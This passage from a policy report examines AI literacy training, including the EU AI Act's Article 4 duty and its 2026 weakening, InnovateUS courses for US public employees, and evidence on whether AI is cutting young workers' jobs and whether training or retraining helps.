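A colleague who does the same job is in some ways a better source of examples than a conference speaker, because the colleague's uses of AI already fit the work. In the Thomson Reuters survey, more than two-thirds of professionals said they had experimented with AI tools voluntarily or held informal learning sessions with colleagues.

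But people often conceal their use of AI. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, in fields such as law, data science and human resources (*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, 2026). Participants said they learned from colleagues who shared what they knew. Yet they also valued being able to remove the signs of AI's help from their work, and saw this as confirmation of their own expertise.

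Earlier researchers had mostly attributed hidden AI use to shame or a wish for status. Xia and colleagues add professional pride. Rewriting an AI draft until it reads like one's own work requires knowing the subject well, so it feels like proof of skill. But colleagues who see the good report that results can't see how it was produced, so they miss the chance to learn from it.

When people hide their use of AI, they also hide its failures. If a chatbot keeps inventing references to design standards and a planner quietly corrects them, nobody else in the office learns to look out for the problem. Colleagues could provide the examples of failure that a workshop built on success leaves out, but only if they feel able to talk about them.

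Nineteen interviews cannot show how common it is for people to hide their AI use. The researchers also excluded people whose employers banned AI tools, who may have the strongest reason to hide their use. They did not measure how much anyone learned, so the loss of learning is a plausible inference from what people said about their work.

Nielsen suggests monthly sessions in which staff show each other their AI prompts, after which the employer turns the most common techniques into official procedures. The sessions would cost little, but staff have good reason to keep quiet if the employer treats time saved as a reason to cut jobs. To get honest examples, an employer could first promise that nobody will lose their job because of what they show, then ask each person to bring one use that worked and one that went wrong.

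## Training for everyone: the European duty on employers and the InnovateUS courses

The European Union has tried to reach everyone who uses AI at work by placing a legal duty on employers, and the American non-profit InnovateUS offers short courses to public employees across the United States. Nobody has yet shown that either reduces wrong decisions about AI. InnovateUS's surveys show that some public employees avoid AI because they don't know whether they are allowed to use it, and a course alone cannot settle that.

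### Who the European duty covers

The duty is in Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 February 2025. It falls on "providers", which develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and "deployers", which use them for work. An insurer that gives its claims handlers an AI assistant is a deployer, and so is a city that uses AI to time its traffic signals. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* confirms that the duty applies to all providers and deployers, not only those involved in risky uses.

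Employers also have to think about freelancers and others who use AI on their behalf, according to DLA Piper's *AI Literacy* (2025). Technical experts may need training too, because someone who can build a model may not know its legal and ethical risks. The European Commission, which proposes and helps to enforce EU law, rejects any exemption for people who supervise an AI system's decisions. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) explains that literacy matters more for them, since they cannot properly oversee a system they don't understand.

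The Act defines AI literacy as "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow people to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of AI's opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, uses the same definition. The definition is reasonable, but it includes no way to test whether someone meets it. A claims handler could be aware that the assistant makes mistakes and still miss most of them.

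The definition also fits the duty awkwardly, because it describes the skills of providers, deployers and people affected by AI, whereas Article 4 is about employees. Cabral (2025) discusses the possibility that the definition cannot apply to Article 4, which would leave the duty without content. Law firms have nevertheless advised clients to treat the duty as binding.

### From a sufficient level to support

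The European duty originally required employers "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" (quoted in Whittaker, *AI literacy*). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this wording on 27 July 2026. Employers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

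Suppose an insurer trains 200 claims handlers for an hour and then tests them, and 60 miss an obviously flawed draft. Under the original text, a regulator could have asked whether the handlers' AI literacy was sufficient, and the insurer might have answered that it had done its best. Under the new text, the 60 failures are not a breach in themselves.

The regulator could still ask whether the training suited the job. Employers must still take account of what their staff already know, where they will use AI and whom it will affect. A general video about chatbots might be hard to defend as training for staff who decide whether a family's insurance will pay for a hotel.

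The change is smaller than it seems, because the original duty already required only best efforts and the Act never specified what level of AI literacy was sufficient.

### Weak enforcement

National regulators could not enforce Article 4 until 2 or 3 August 2026 (law firms disagree on the date). By then, the weaker text had been in force for about a week. For almost 18 months before that, employers had a duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but no regulator could act against those who ignored it.

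Private lawsuits were possible during that time, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission’s AI Literacy Q&As*. But a customer who sued over a wrongly rejected claim would probably have to show that training would have prevented the error. The experiments with consultants and physicians provide little support for that argument.

Cabral notes that the Act sets no fine for breaching Article 4, so regulators have only non-financial powers unless another law adds to them. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* mentions penalties as well as remedial measures, so lawyers have given employers different accounts of what they risk.

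Employers don't need a formal certificate, but CMS says they should keep records of training sessions and workshops. These records show who attended but not what they learned. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell tracked who had completed its compulsory AI training and still filed invented material in court.

### Whether lawmakers were right to weaken it

The Commission originally wanted to replace the duty with encouragement, according to *EU AI Act Article 4 AI literacy*, a blog post by the vendor Annexa. The European Parliament voted in March 2026 to keep a duty but lower its standard, and the final text is close to that position.

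The preamble to the amendment argues that a strict duty does not suit every organisation and creates extra work, particularly for small firms. It refers to data on this burden but gives no figures. The argument is plausible because designing a course takes time however few people attend. If a five-person engineering office spends ten hours preparing a one-hour course, the total is 15 hours, or three hours per employee. A firm with 5,000 employees could spend 200 hours preparing a course of the same length and would need just over one hour per employee.

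That supports giving small firms ready-made material as much as it supports relaxing the duty. The amendment partly does this by requiring the Commission to publish practical examples and governments to support employers. The Commission had already published a collection of training practices, but it did not plan to issue industry-specific guidance, according to Data Protection Report.

According to the preamble, AI literacy should also be a priority for employers "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". This is less convincing, because employers may train their staff less than the public would want when others suffer some of the harm from wrong decisions.

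A better reason for the change is that nobody knows how to measure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Published tests have no established pass mark for any job, and self-ratings are a poor substitute. If regulators had insisted on proof, employers might have given staff easy quizzes that everyone passed.

Supporters of the duty were relieved that it survived. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the outcome as a pragmatic adjustment, though AI Campus provides AI courses and so benefits when employers need them.

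The timing is harder to defend than the wording, because the same amendment that weakened the general duty also postponed a stricter one. That stricter duty, in a separate part of the AI Act, requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The amendment delayed it from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

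### What European employers did

No published survey appears to measure how many employers trained their staff because of Article 4, or whether those staff learned anything. Travers Smith's *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement* reports that many organisations started training programmes without knowing whether they were doing enough. This is a law firm's impression, and organisations that consult law firms are probably more careful than most.

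About half the chatbot users in the Italian survey had no AI training several months after the duty began. But some of them used chatbots only at home, which the duty does not cover, so the survey cannot show how many employers broke the law.

Measuring the law's effect would be difficult even with better data. The duty began on the same day throughout the EU, so there are no EU employers without it to use as a comparison. Researchers could compare workers in the EU with similar workers in Switzerland, but they would need test results from before February 2025 to know whether the two groups started at the same level.

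### What InnovateUS teaches

InnovateUS offers public employees self-paced online courses. Its main course on generative AI has a 35-minute part on using AI in government and a 32-minute part on risks, according to InnovateUS. The total is 67 minutes, compared with about half an hour for the briefing that did not help BCG's consultants and about 20 hours for the course for physicians in Pakistan.

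InnovateUS published its first research report in October 2026. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, in which the researchers Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu introduce the report, says InnovateUS has trained more than 250,000 people, including 32,981 in Washington, DC, 29,000 in Indiana and 28,000 in Ohio. The total also counts people who took courses in data analysis and in designing services around their users, so the number trained in AI may be lower.

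*51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) covers 106,300 survey responses from before a course and 67,002 from afterwards, dating from June 2024 to May 2026. Before their first course, 51% of respondents had never used generative AI, and another 14% had used it only outside work. This matches the statement in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use* (McCue, 2026) that nearly two-thirds had no experience with it at work.

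These figures probably overstate how many public employees are new to AI today. The share of US public employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 17% in mid-2023 to 43% in late 2025, according to Gallup figures in Smart Cities Dive (2026). The figures here combine two years of responses, which hides most of that change. Most respondents had also chosen to take a course, which experienced users may have had less reason to do.

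Among people who did not use AI, 28% said it did not apply to their role, 23% did not know how to use it and 19% were unsure whether they were allowed to. Blake concludes that the problem is a lack of awareness, skill and clear rules rather than cultural resistance. But the survey is not good evidence against resistance, because people who strongly object to AI are unlikely to sign up for a course on it. Those who said AI did not apply to their role may also have been objecting politely, or they may have been right.

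Many could also misjudge whether AI is useful in their role. McCue reports that people less familiar with AI knew little about what it could do beyond writing reports and summarising files. The startup founders had a similar difficulty before they saw how other companies used AI. A caseworker who thinks of AI as a way to write reports may see no use for it in a job that is mostly home visits, even though it could help find the right service for a family.

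### What the surveys after the courses can show

After the courses, participants reported feeling more confident and finding it easier to imagine practical uses for AI. Beginners improved the most, probably in part because they had the most room to improve.

There were 37% fewer responses after the courses than before them, so the loss of dissatisfied participants may have inflated the improvement.

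In a New York State pilot with InnovateUS courses, 41% of participants had never used generative AI and 87% had no previous training. GovTech reports that overall confidence rose by 36%, which is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. It could mean that the average rating rose from 2.5 to 3.4 out of 5, or that the share of people who felt confident rose by 36 percentage points. Participants also received a secure AI assistant, so some of their confidence may have come from months of practice or from knowing that the state had approved the tool.

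None of these surveys tested whether participants could spot a wrong answer, and greater confidence does not prove that they could. The InnovateUS report says it measured confidence and intended use, not what people later did or whether public services improved.

Following participants for longer would help only if there were a comparison group. Public employees' use of AI rose by 26 percentage points in ten quarters, so six months after a course, around five more people in every hundred would probably be using AI even if the course had no effect. InnovateUS trains enough people to measure the course's effect easily. If a state randomly chose 5,000 employees to take the course now and another 5,000 to take it six months later, the margin of error on the difference in AI use between the two groups would be only about two points.

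Rainie and Porumbescu mention a pilot in Pennsylvania, where 175 trained state employees reported saving an average of 95 minutes on days when they used ChatGPT. An employee who used it one day in five would save an average of 19 minutes per working day. These are the employees' own estimates. Everyone received both the training and the tool, so the time saved cannot be credited to the training.

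Rainie and Porumbescu also describe a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no AI training and used ChatGPT to help write a report for a children's court. The worker pasted in confidential family details and did not notice that ChatGPT's text understated signs of danger. Rainie and Porumbescu present this as a risk of failing to train staff.

Training might have prevented the privacy breach, since many people do not realise that text they paste into a public chatbot leaves their employer's control. A clear rule against entering case details could also have prevented it. It is less clear that an AI course would have helped with the missed danger signs, because recognising them is part of a child protection worker's expertise.

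### The US government's list of what to teach

In February 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued a voluntary AI literacy framework for state employment agencies, job centres, community colleges and other training providers. It creates no new legal requirements, according to Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers*. The EU, by contrast, imposes a duty on employers but does not prescribe the content of their courses.

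*U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy* (Girdley) lists five content areas. Two of them, directing AI and evaluating its output, are everyday skills that were missing from Long and Magerko's 2020 list of competencies. The table uses these areas to separate what a course can teach from what an employer has to decide.

| Area in the US framework | What a course can teach | What the employer has to decide |
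|---|---|---|
| Understanding AI principles | Why a fluent answer can be false | Little or nothing |
| Exploring uses of AI | Examples from similar jobs | Which procedures staff may change |
| Directing AI effectively | Practice in giving instructions and context | Which tools staff may use |
| Evaluating AI outputs | Practice in finding errors in realistic drafts | How much time staff get for checking, and who signs the result |
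| Using AI responsibly | Why confidentiality and bias matter | Which information staff may enter, and which decisions need a person |

The framework also has seven principles for teaching, including hands-on practice and teaching in the context of people's work. These are sensible but difficult to follow in an hour-long course for employees of every kind. Teaching in context probably matters most for evaluating output, because an engineer needs engineering knowledge to find an error in a pavement report. A highway department could use the InnovateUS course for the basics and add an exercise with its own documents.

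A list of subjects does not show that teaching them works. BCG's briefing touched on most of the five areas, but many consultants still relied on GPT-4 and got the wrong answer.

### Permission to use AI

The 19% of non-users who were unsure whether they could use AI are about 10% of everyone surveyed, if "non-users" means the 51% who had never tried it. If half of them started using AI once they had clear permission, the share of public employees using it would rise by about five percentage points. The actual effect is unknown, because people who are unsure about the rules may also lack the skill or the interest.

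A general course cannot resolve this uncertainty. InnovateUS teaches people from thousands of offices and can explain that some agencies ban public chatbots, but only the caseworker's own agency can say whether the caseworker may use one. In the Gallup survey, 37% of public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy. Blake describes this as the share of organisations that have one, but some agencies may have a policy that their staff have never seen. Those agencies need only tell their staff about it.

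*Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a survey of 130 public employees in Scotland. Many used AI at work, even though respondents rated their trust in it at an average of 4.5 out of 10 and faced rules "full of grey areas". The sample is small and may not be typical, but it suggests that a missing rule can lead cautious employees to avoid useful tools and less cautious ones to decide for themselves what is safe.

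A useful rule can be short. A transportation agency might tell its planners that they may use the agency's own AI assistant to summarise public documents and draft letters, but must never enter the names of people injured in crashes. An engineer would have to check every figure before it goes into a published report. The rule should also name someone to ask about cases it does not cover.

Such a rule may also count towards the European duty, since Ropes & Gray describe organisations that educate staff through training, policies or both. But a rule does not give anyone the skill to follow it. Planners allowed to use an assistant still need to know what it is good for, and an order to check every figure achieves little if nobody has time to do it.

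A state could measure how much each approach contributes by randomly assigning offices to receive the course, a one-page rule, both or neither. It would need to assign whole offices rather than individual employees, because colleagues would soon tell each other about a new rule. Six months later, it could count how many employees in each group used AI, how many had entered confidential information into an unapproved tool and how many accepted a flawed draft in a short exercise.

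## Whether knowing little about AI puts a job at risk

Qian and colleagues warned that transportation professionals who know little about AI could lose their jobs. Training can prevent this only if three claims are true, each of which needs separate evidence: AI is reducing the number of jobs in some occupations, the people who know least about AI are the ones losing them, and teaching those people saves their jobs.

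There is fairly good evidence that young people's employment has fallen in occupations where AI could do much of the work, though AI may not be the main cause. Evidence is mixed on whether AI skills help a person get or keep a job. No published study appears to show that training staff in AI reduces the number who lose their jobs.

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed US figures come from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, based on ratings of how far a large language model could take over each occupation's tasks.

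Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had grown as fast as the rest, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in 2022. They had 89, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI.

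The cause of the young workers' shortfall is less clear, because exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, such as employing more graduates. The researchers compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for several such differences, using two sets of firms.

| Adjusted for | Gap for ages 22–25, firms followed since 2018 (percentage points) | Gap for ages 22–25, firms followed since 2021 (percentage points) |
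|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap. The share of graduates accounts for about half of it in one set of firms and more than two-thirds in the other. Chance could explain what remains. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be especially good at the kind of knowledge degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect.

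Some details point towards AI as a cause. A similar gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's model Claude, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work.

Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

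### Why Danish researchers found almost no effect

A more direct approach is to compare people and firms that use AI with those that do not. Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) did this in Denmark for 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

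They then compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after chatbots arrived. The average difference was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2% in either direction up to December 2024. Most users (85%) said they used the saved time for other work tasks, which may help explain why their hours did not fall.

Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots hired and lost people, including early-career workers, at about the same rates as other workplaces.

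The two studies agree that young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen, but disagree about whether AI adoption explains it. One possible reason for the disagreement is that AI can affect firms that do not use it. An accounting firm without chatbots might lose clients to a rival that has them, or leave a trainee post empty because it expects to need fewer trainees soon. Jobs would then disappear at firms that had not adopted AI, so comparing them with firms that had could miss the effect.

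The Danish data also end 18 months before the American data, and AI tools improved greatly in that time. But the difference in timing cannot explain everything, because the decline among young Danish workers already appears in the Danish data.

### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

A third estimate, covering all white-collar jobs, comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds training. They calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 growth would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

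The 1.5 million shortfall depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The country has about 31.9 million of these jobs, while the trend would have produced 33.4 million. If growth without AI would have been only about 0.7 percentage points a year below the trend since 2019, there would be no shortfall. The fall also began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

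RAISE US has some stake in how people read these figures. It started with more than $500 million for education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

The report describes the missing workers as people employers never hired, rather than people they laid off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same for young workers. Departures, including layoffs, became rarer in both highly exposed and less exposed occupations, and they fell at least as much in the highly exposed ones, so layoffs cannot explain the gap.

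Hiring is weak across the US economy. According to Hartman (2026), in *A frozen job market means nobody's getting laid off*, employers added just 29,000 jobs in September 2026, while new claims for unemployment benefits stayed below 200,000 for four weeks in a row, the longest such run since 1969. A general hiring freeze hurts young people most because they have no job to keep.

A shortage of openings is different from the danger that Qian and colleagues described. If a transportation agency does not replace a junior planner who leaves, the person who misses out is a potential applicant, who may already know a lot about AI. Training the agency's current staff would not help that applicant.

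### What AI skills do for a job application

Employers may still prefer people who know about AI, even if they are hiring fewer of them. Three experiments tested this by randomly adding AI skills to otherwise equivalent CVs, and their results conflict.

In one experiment, 1,725 recruiters in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany chose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in graphic design, office assistance and software engineering. AI skills raised the chance of an interview invitation by 8 to 15 percentage points.

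Another team sent CVs in response to 1,185 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United Kingdom that did not focus mainly on AI. They found no evidence that listing AI skills led to more interviews, though employers advertising more specialised roles seemed to value them.

The economist Nick Drydakis also sent fictitious applications to British employers. Graduates whose CVs and cover letters mentioned business-related AI studies were much more likely to get an interview, and their interviews were for better-paid jobs, according to Higher Ed Dive.

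The experiment with entry-level jobs found no effect, though its sample was probably large enough to detect an eight-point gain. If each advertisement received one CV and about 15% of CVs led to an interview, the margin of error would be roughly four points. The recruiters in the first experiment were judging imaginary people, so they risked nothing by favouring a fashionable skill. Drydakis used real vacancies, but his candidates had formally studied AI, which is harder to exaggerate than a claim on a CV to be good with chatbots.

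The experiment with ordinary entry-level jobs may be the closest match for planners and engineers, because AI is not the main part of their work either. But an experienced engineer is not applying for an entry-level job, and none of the three experiments covered people who already had a job. An employer deciding whom to keep has years of evidence about each person's work, so has much less need to judge them by their CV.

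The advantage of listing AI skills may also shrink as more applicants do it, because skills that everyone lists don't help anyone stand out.

### People who learn AI may already be more employable

Surveys that find better careers among people with AI skills have a selection problem. People who learn about AI may also be more ambitious, better educated or quicker to learn, and employers would value those qualities anyway.

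Suppose a firm has 100 keen employees and 100 reluctant ones, and will lay off 5% of the keen and 15% of the reluctant, whatever training they have had. If 60 keen and 20 reluctant employees take an AI course, six of the 80 who take it will lose their jobs (7.5%), compared with 14 of the 120 who do not (11.7%). The course has no effect on layoffs, but the rate is more than a third lower among those who take it because more of them are keen.

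Humlum and Vestergaard reduced this problem by comparing changes over time, so any pay lead that users had before they adopted chatbots would not count as a benefit of AI. They found no gain in average pay or hours for users. *Large language models, small labor market effects*, an earlier version of their paper, reports the same for intensive users and early adopters.

The Danish study is the best evidence against the idea that people lost work because they knew little about AI, at least up to the end of 2024. If people who ignored AI were losing their jobs because of it, their hours should have fallen behind those of users, and the study did not find this. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers found people through their workplaces and may have missed some who had already lost their jobs. Using a chatbot is also not the same as understanding one.

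One finding in the study hints that AI helps some careers. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. But ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to look for better jobs, so the chatbots may not have caused these gains.

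Random assignment would solve the selection problem. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali et al., 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, will test whether giving some job applicants an AI skills module before recruitment begins improves their chances of being hired and their performance at work.

A positive result could overstate the benefit of training if the applicants compete for the same jobs. Suppose 100 trained and 100 untrained people apply for 40 jobs, and 24 trained and 16 untrained people are hired. The trained group's hiring rate is eight percentage points higher (24% against 16%). But without any training, 20% of each group would probably have been hired. Because the number of jobs stays at 40, half of the eight-point gap is a loss to the untrained group.

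### Young people use AI most and have lost most

Pew's survey found that young adults use chatbots more than older adults do and feel more confident with them. Yet in occupations exposed to AI, workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse than older workers, which suggests that unfamiliarity with AI is not the main reason people lose work to it.

This counts against low AI knowledge as an explanation for the overall pattern. But among 24-year-olds applying for the same software job, those who understand AI may still do better than those who don't. ADP's records cannot show whether they do, because they contain no measure of AI knowledge. Frequent use is also weak evidence of knowledge, as AICOS scores do not vary with age.

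Experience seems to protect workers' jobs more than familiarity with AI does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which can be learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in those that rely more on tacit knowledge.

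A language model can answer questions about the design manual as well as a new traffic engineer who has studied it thoroughly. A colleague with 20 years in the job also knows which junctions flood and which contractors cut corners, and little of that is written down. If this unwritten knowledge is what protects experienced staff, a young engineer may gain more job security from a year of supervised site work than from an AI course, though they usually need to be hired before they can get that experience.

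### When eight people can do the work of ten

Suppose that AI skills do decide who keeps a job. It still would not follow that teaching everyone saves jobs.

A hypothetical consultancy has ten engineers who each complete 40 traffic studies a year, or 400 in total. With AI, a trained engineer can complete 50, while an untrained one still completes 40. If clients want no more than 400 studies, eight trained engineers can do all the work.

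If five engineers take the course, they complete 250 studies, and the firm needs only four of the other five for the remaining 150. One untrained engineer loses their job, and all five trained engineers keep theirs. If all ten take it, the firm needs only eight people, so two trained engineers lose their jobs. Each engineer is safer with the training than without it, but training all ten instead of five increases job losses from one to two.

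Refusing training is still risky for the firm. A rival with trained staff could offer cheaper studies and take its clients, which would put all ten jobs at risk. Training may therefore save jobs at one firm partly by moving the losses to another.

### How cheaper work can save the jobs

The weak point of this example is its strict limit of 400 studies, because clients may order more if AI makes studies cheaper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how strongly demand responds to price.

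Economists call that response the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, a 1% fall in price raises the amount people buy by about 1%. In the example, AI cuts the labour needed for each study by 20%, so the firm needs one engineer for every 50 studies. If the price also falls by 20%, clients order 400 × 0.8^(−*e*) studies, where *e* is the elasticity.

| Elasticity of demand | Studies ordered | Engineers needed |
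|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 447 | 9 |
| 1 | 500 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 559 | 11 |

All ten engineers keep their jobs if the elasticity is 1, and the firm hires more if it is higher. But the price of a study may fall by less than the labour it requires. If salaries make up half the cost of a study, the price might fall by 10%, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.1 to save all ten jobs.

Public agencies, which employed nearly half the people in the transportation survey, do not sell most of their work, so their demand for staff depends on budgets and on how much work is waiting. An agency with 100 overdue safety studies could keep all ten engineers and clear the backlog in a year. After that, it would have to find them other work or cut staff, and the engineers' knowledge of AI would not determine which it did.

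The startups that Kim and colleagues studied earned more after their AI workshops but did not plan to hire more people. Total employment in the US occupations most exposed to AI has still kept growing, though more slowly than in other occupations, so demand may be absorbing much of the time AI saves. Irwin and Brown report a proposal that would add jobs directly, which a course cannot do. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, argues that governments should aim for full employment, using revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education.

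### Who could cope with losing a job

New jobs will not necessarily suit the people who lose old ones. Ramírez and colleagues expect much of the growth to be in healthcare, construction and management, and much of the decline in office support, retail and transportation. They estimate that only about one in seven workers who need to change jobs could do so with little or no retraining. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification, so a displaced claims handler who wants to become a nurse needs a nursing qualification far more than skill with chatbots.

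*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) measures how well people in 356 US occupations could cope with losing their jobs. Its index of "adaptive capacity" combines savings, age, how far a person's skills transfer to other work, and the number of jobs nearby. People with savings can afford a longer search, for example, and those in a large city have more employers to choose from.

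They found that workers who are highly exposed to AI are often not the most vulnerable. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. About 6.1 million workers are in occupations, mostly clerical and administrative, with high exposure and low capacity to adapt. In a transportation agency, an office clerk may therefore need more help than an engineer whose work is just as exposed.

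The index describes occupations, so it can be wrong about individuals. An engineer with large debts in a small town may be less able to adapt than a clerk with savings in Chicago. The index also does not predict who will lose a job. It was not built to measure AI knowledge, so it cannot show whether an AI course would make anyone more adaptable.

Losing a job is hard to recover from even without AI. More than a third of long-tenured US workers who had lost their jobs were not working in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*. Whether public retraining helps them find new jobs is a separate question from whether AI training would have kept them in their old ones.

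## US public retraining of workers from exposed occupations

Americans who lose their jobs can apply for free training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), a 2014 federal law. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) found that trainees from occupations exposed to AI later earned considerably more than similar people who received only job-search help. In the Google DeepMind study *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) found that the programmes rarely moved people into work less open to automation.

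Both findings can be true, because the researchers measured different kinds of automation and mostly studied different people. Neither shows whether AI literacy training works, since most of the courses trained people for another occupation.

### Who enters and what they learn

Anyone looking for work can get career advice and help finding vacancies at a local job centre. Training is harder to get because a caseworker has to approve it. Jacobs and Canedy analysed 23.8 million periods of participation, and only 4.5% included training.

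Two programmes pay for most of the training. The Adult programme gives priority to people with low incomes or on public benefits, while the Dislocated Worker programme serves people who have been laid off or given notice of a layoff. Together they give about 200,000 people a year training vouchers worth roughly $500 million in total, or $2,500 each. Trainees choose from more than 75,000 courses but have no comparable figures on how well each one works.

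Fifty-six percent of trainees take courses that prepare them for a particular occupation, and about 1% enter registered apprenticeships. Before training, trainees' most common jobs were customer service representative, cashier and freight mover. Afterwards, 16% drove heavy trucks and another 13% were registered nurses, practical nurses or medical assistants.

### How the programmes record results

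States use unemployment insurance records to report participants' earnings in the three quarters before they entered a programme and in the quarters after they left. Information on occupations is much less complete because local workforce boards can decide whether to report it. Hyman and colleagues had complete occupation codes for 22% of periods of training. After further checks, they could analyse 108,215 of about 1.67 million periods.

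Official reports focus on participants' employment and earnings after they leave the programmes. The Brookings Institution review *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that 70% of participants in the core programmes in 2023 had jobs in the second and fourth quarters after leaving. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have found work anyway.

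### Matching trainees with people who did not train

Hyman and colleagues matched trainees with similar people who had received only job search help. For example, a 40-year-old cashier in Ohio who took a nursing course and left the programme in 2019 would be matched with someone who left that year and had worked in the same broad group of occupations, with a similar level of AI exposure. The match would also be as close as possible in age, sex, education, location and other traits. The difference between the two people's later earnings is the estimated return to training.

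The main measure of AI exposure predates ChatGPT. Seven people used 23 questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, to rate how well machine learning could do each work activity in an occupation. The researchers averaged the answers, giving more weight to activities more important to the job, and called an occupation highly exposed if it scored above the median. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were the largest groups of trainees from the most exposed fifth of occupations, while freight movers, forklift drivers and packers were the largest from the least exposed fifth.

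The scores are tightly bunched, with a median of 3.46 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so occupations just above and just below the cutoff may hardly differ. Moving the cutoff did not change the overall pattern.

The table shows results from the paper's August 2025 version, in 2010 dollars. The first two rows split the trainees by their old occupation, and the last two split the same people by the occupation they hoped to enter.

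| Trainees | Average quarterly earnings before | Quarterly gain over matches |
|---|---|---|
| From more exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 |
| From less exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 |
| Aiming at more exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 |
| Aiming at less exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 |

Every group gained, but people from more exposed occupations gained 25% less than the others. Hyman and colleagues also report that people who aimed at "AI-intensive" work gained 29% less than people from exposed occupations who took more general training. The 29% comes from comparing $1,039 with $1,466, but the $1,466 is an average for everyone from an exposed occupation, including those who aimed at another exposed job. Comparing people by their target alone ($1,039 against $2,272) gives a gap of 54%.

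"AI-intensive" jobs are those with many tasks that AI could do, whether or not the people in them build or use AI. Someone who trains as an office clerk is training for AI-intensive work even if the course never mentions AI. The lower gains therefore do not show that learning about AI reduces pay.

### What matching leaves out

Trainees and their matches had earned almost the same before entering, even though the researchers did not match them on earnings, which makes the comparison more believable. But 30% of the trainees from exposed occupations had a job when they entered, compared with 20% of their matches. Hyman and colleagues treat caseworkers' decisions about who trains as partly random, but caseworkers may favour applicants who seem likely to finish a course and find work. The records contain no measure of applicants' determination.

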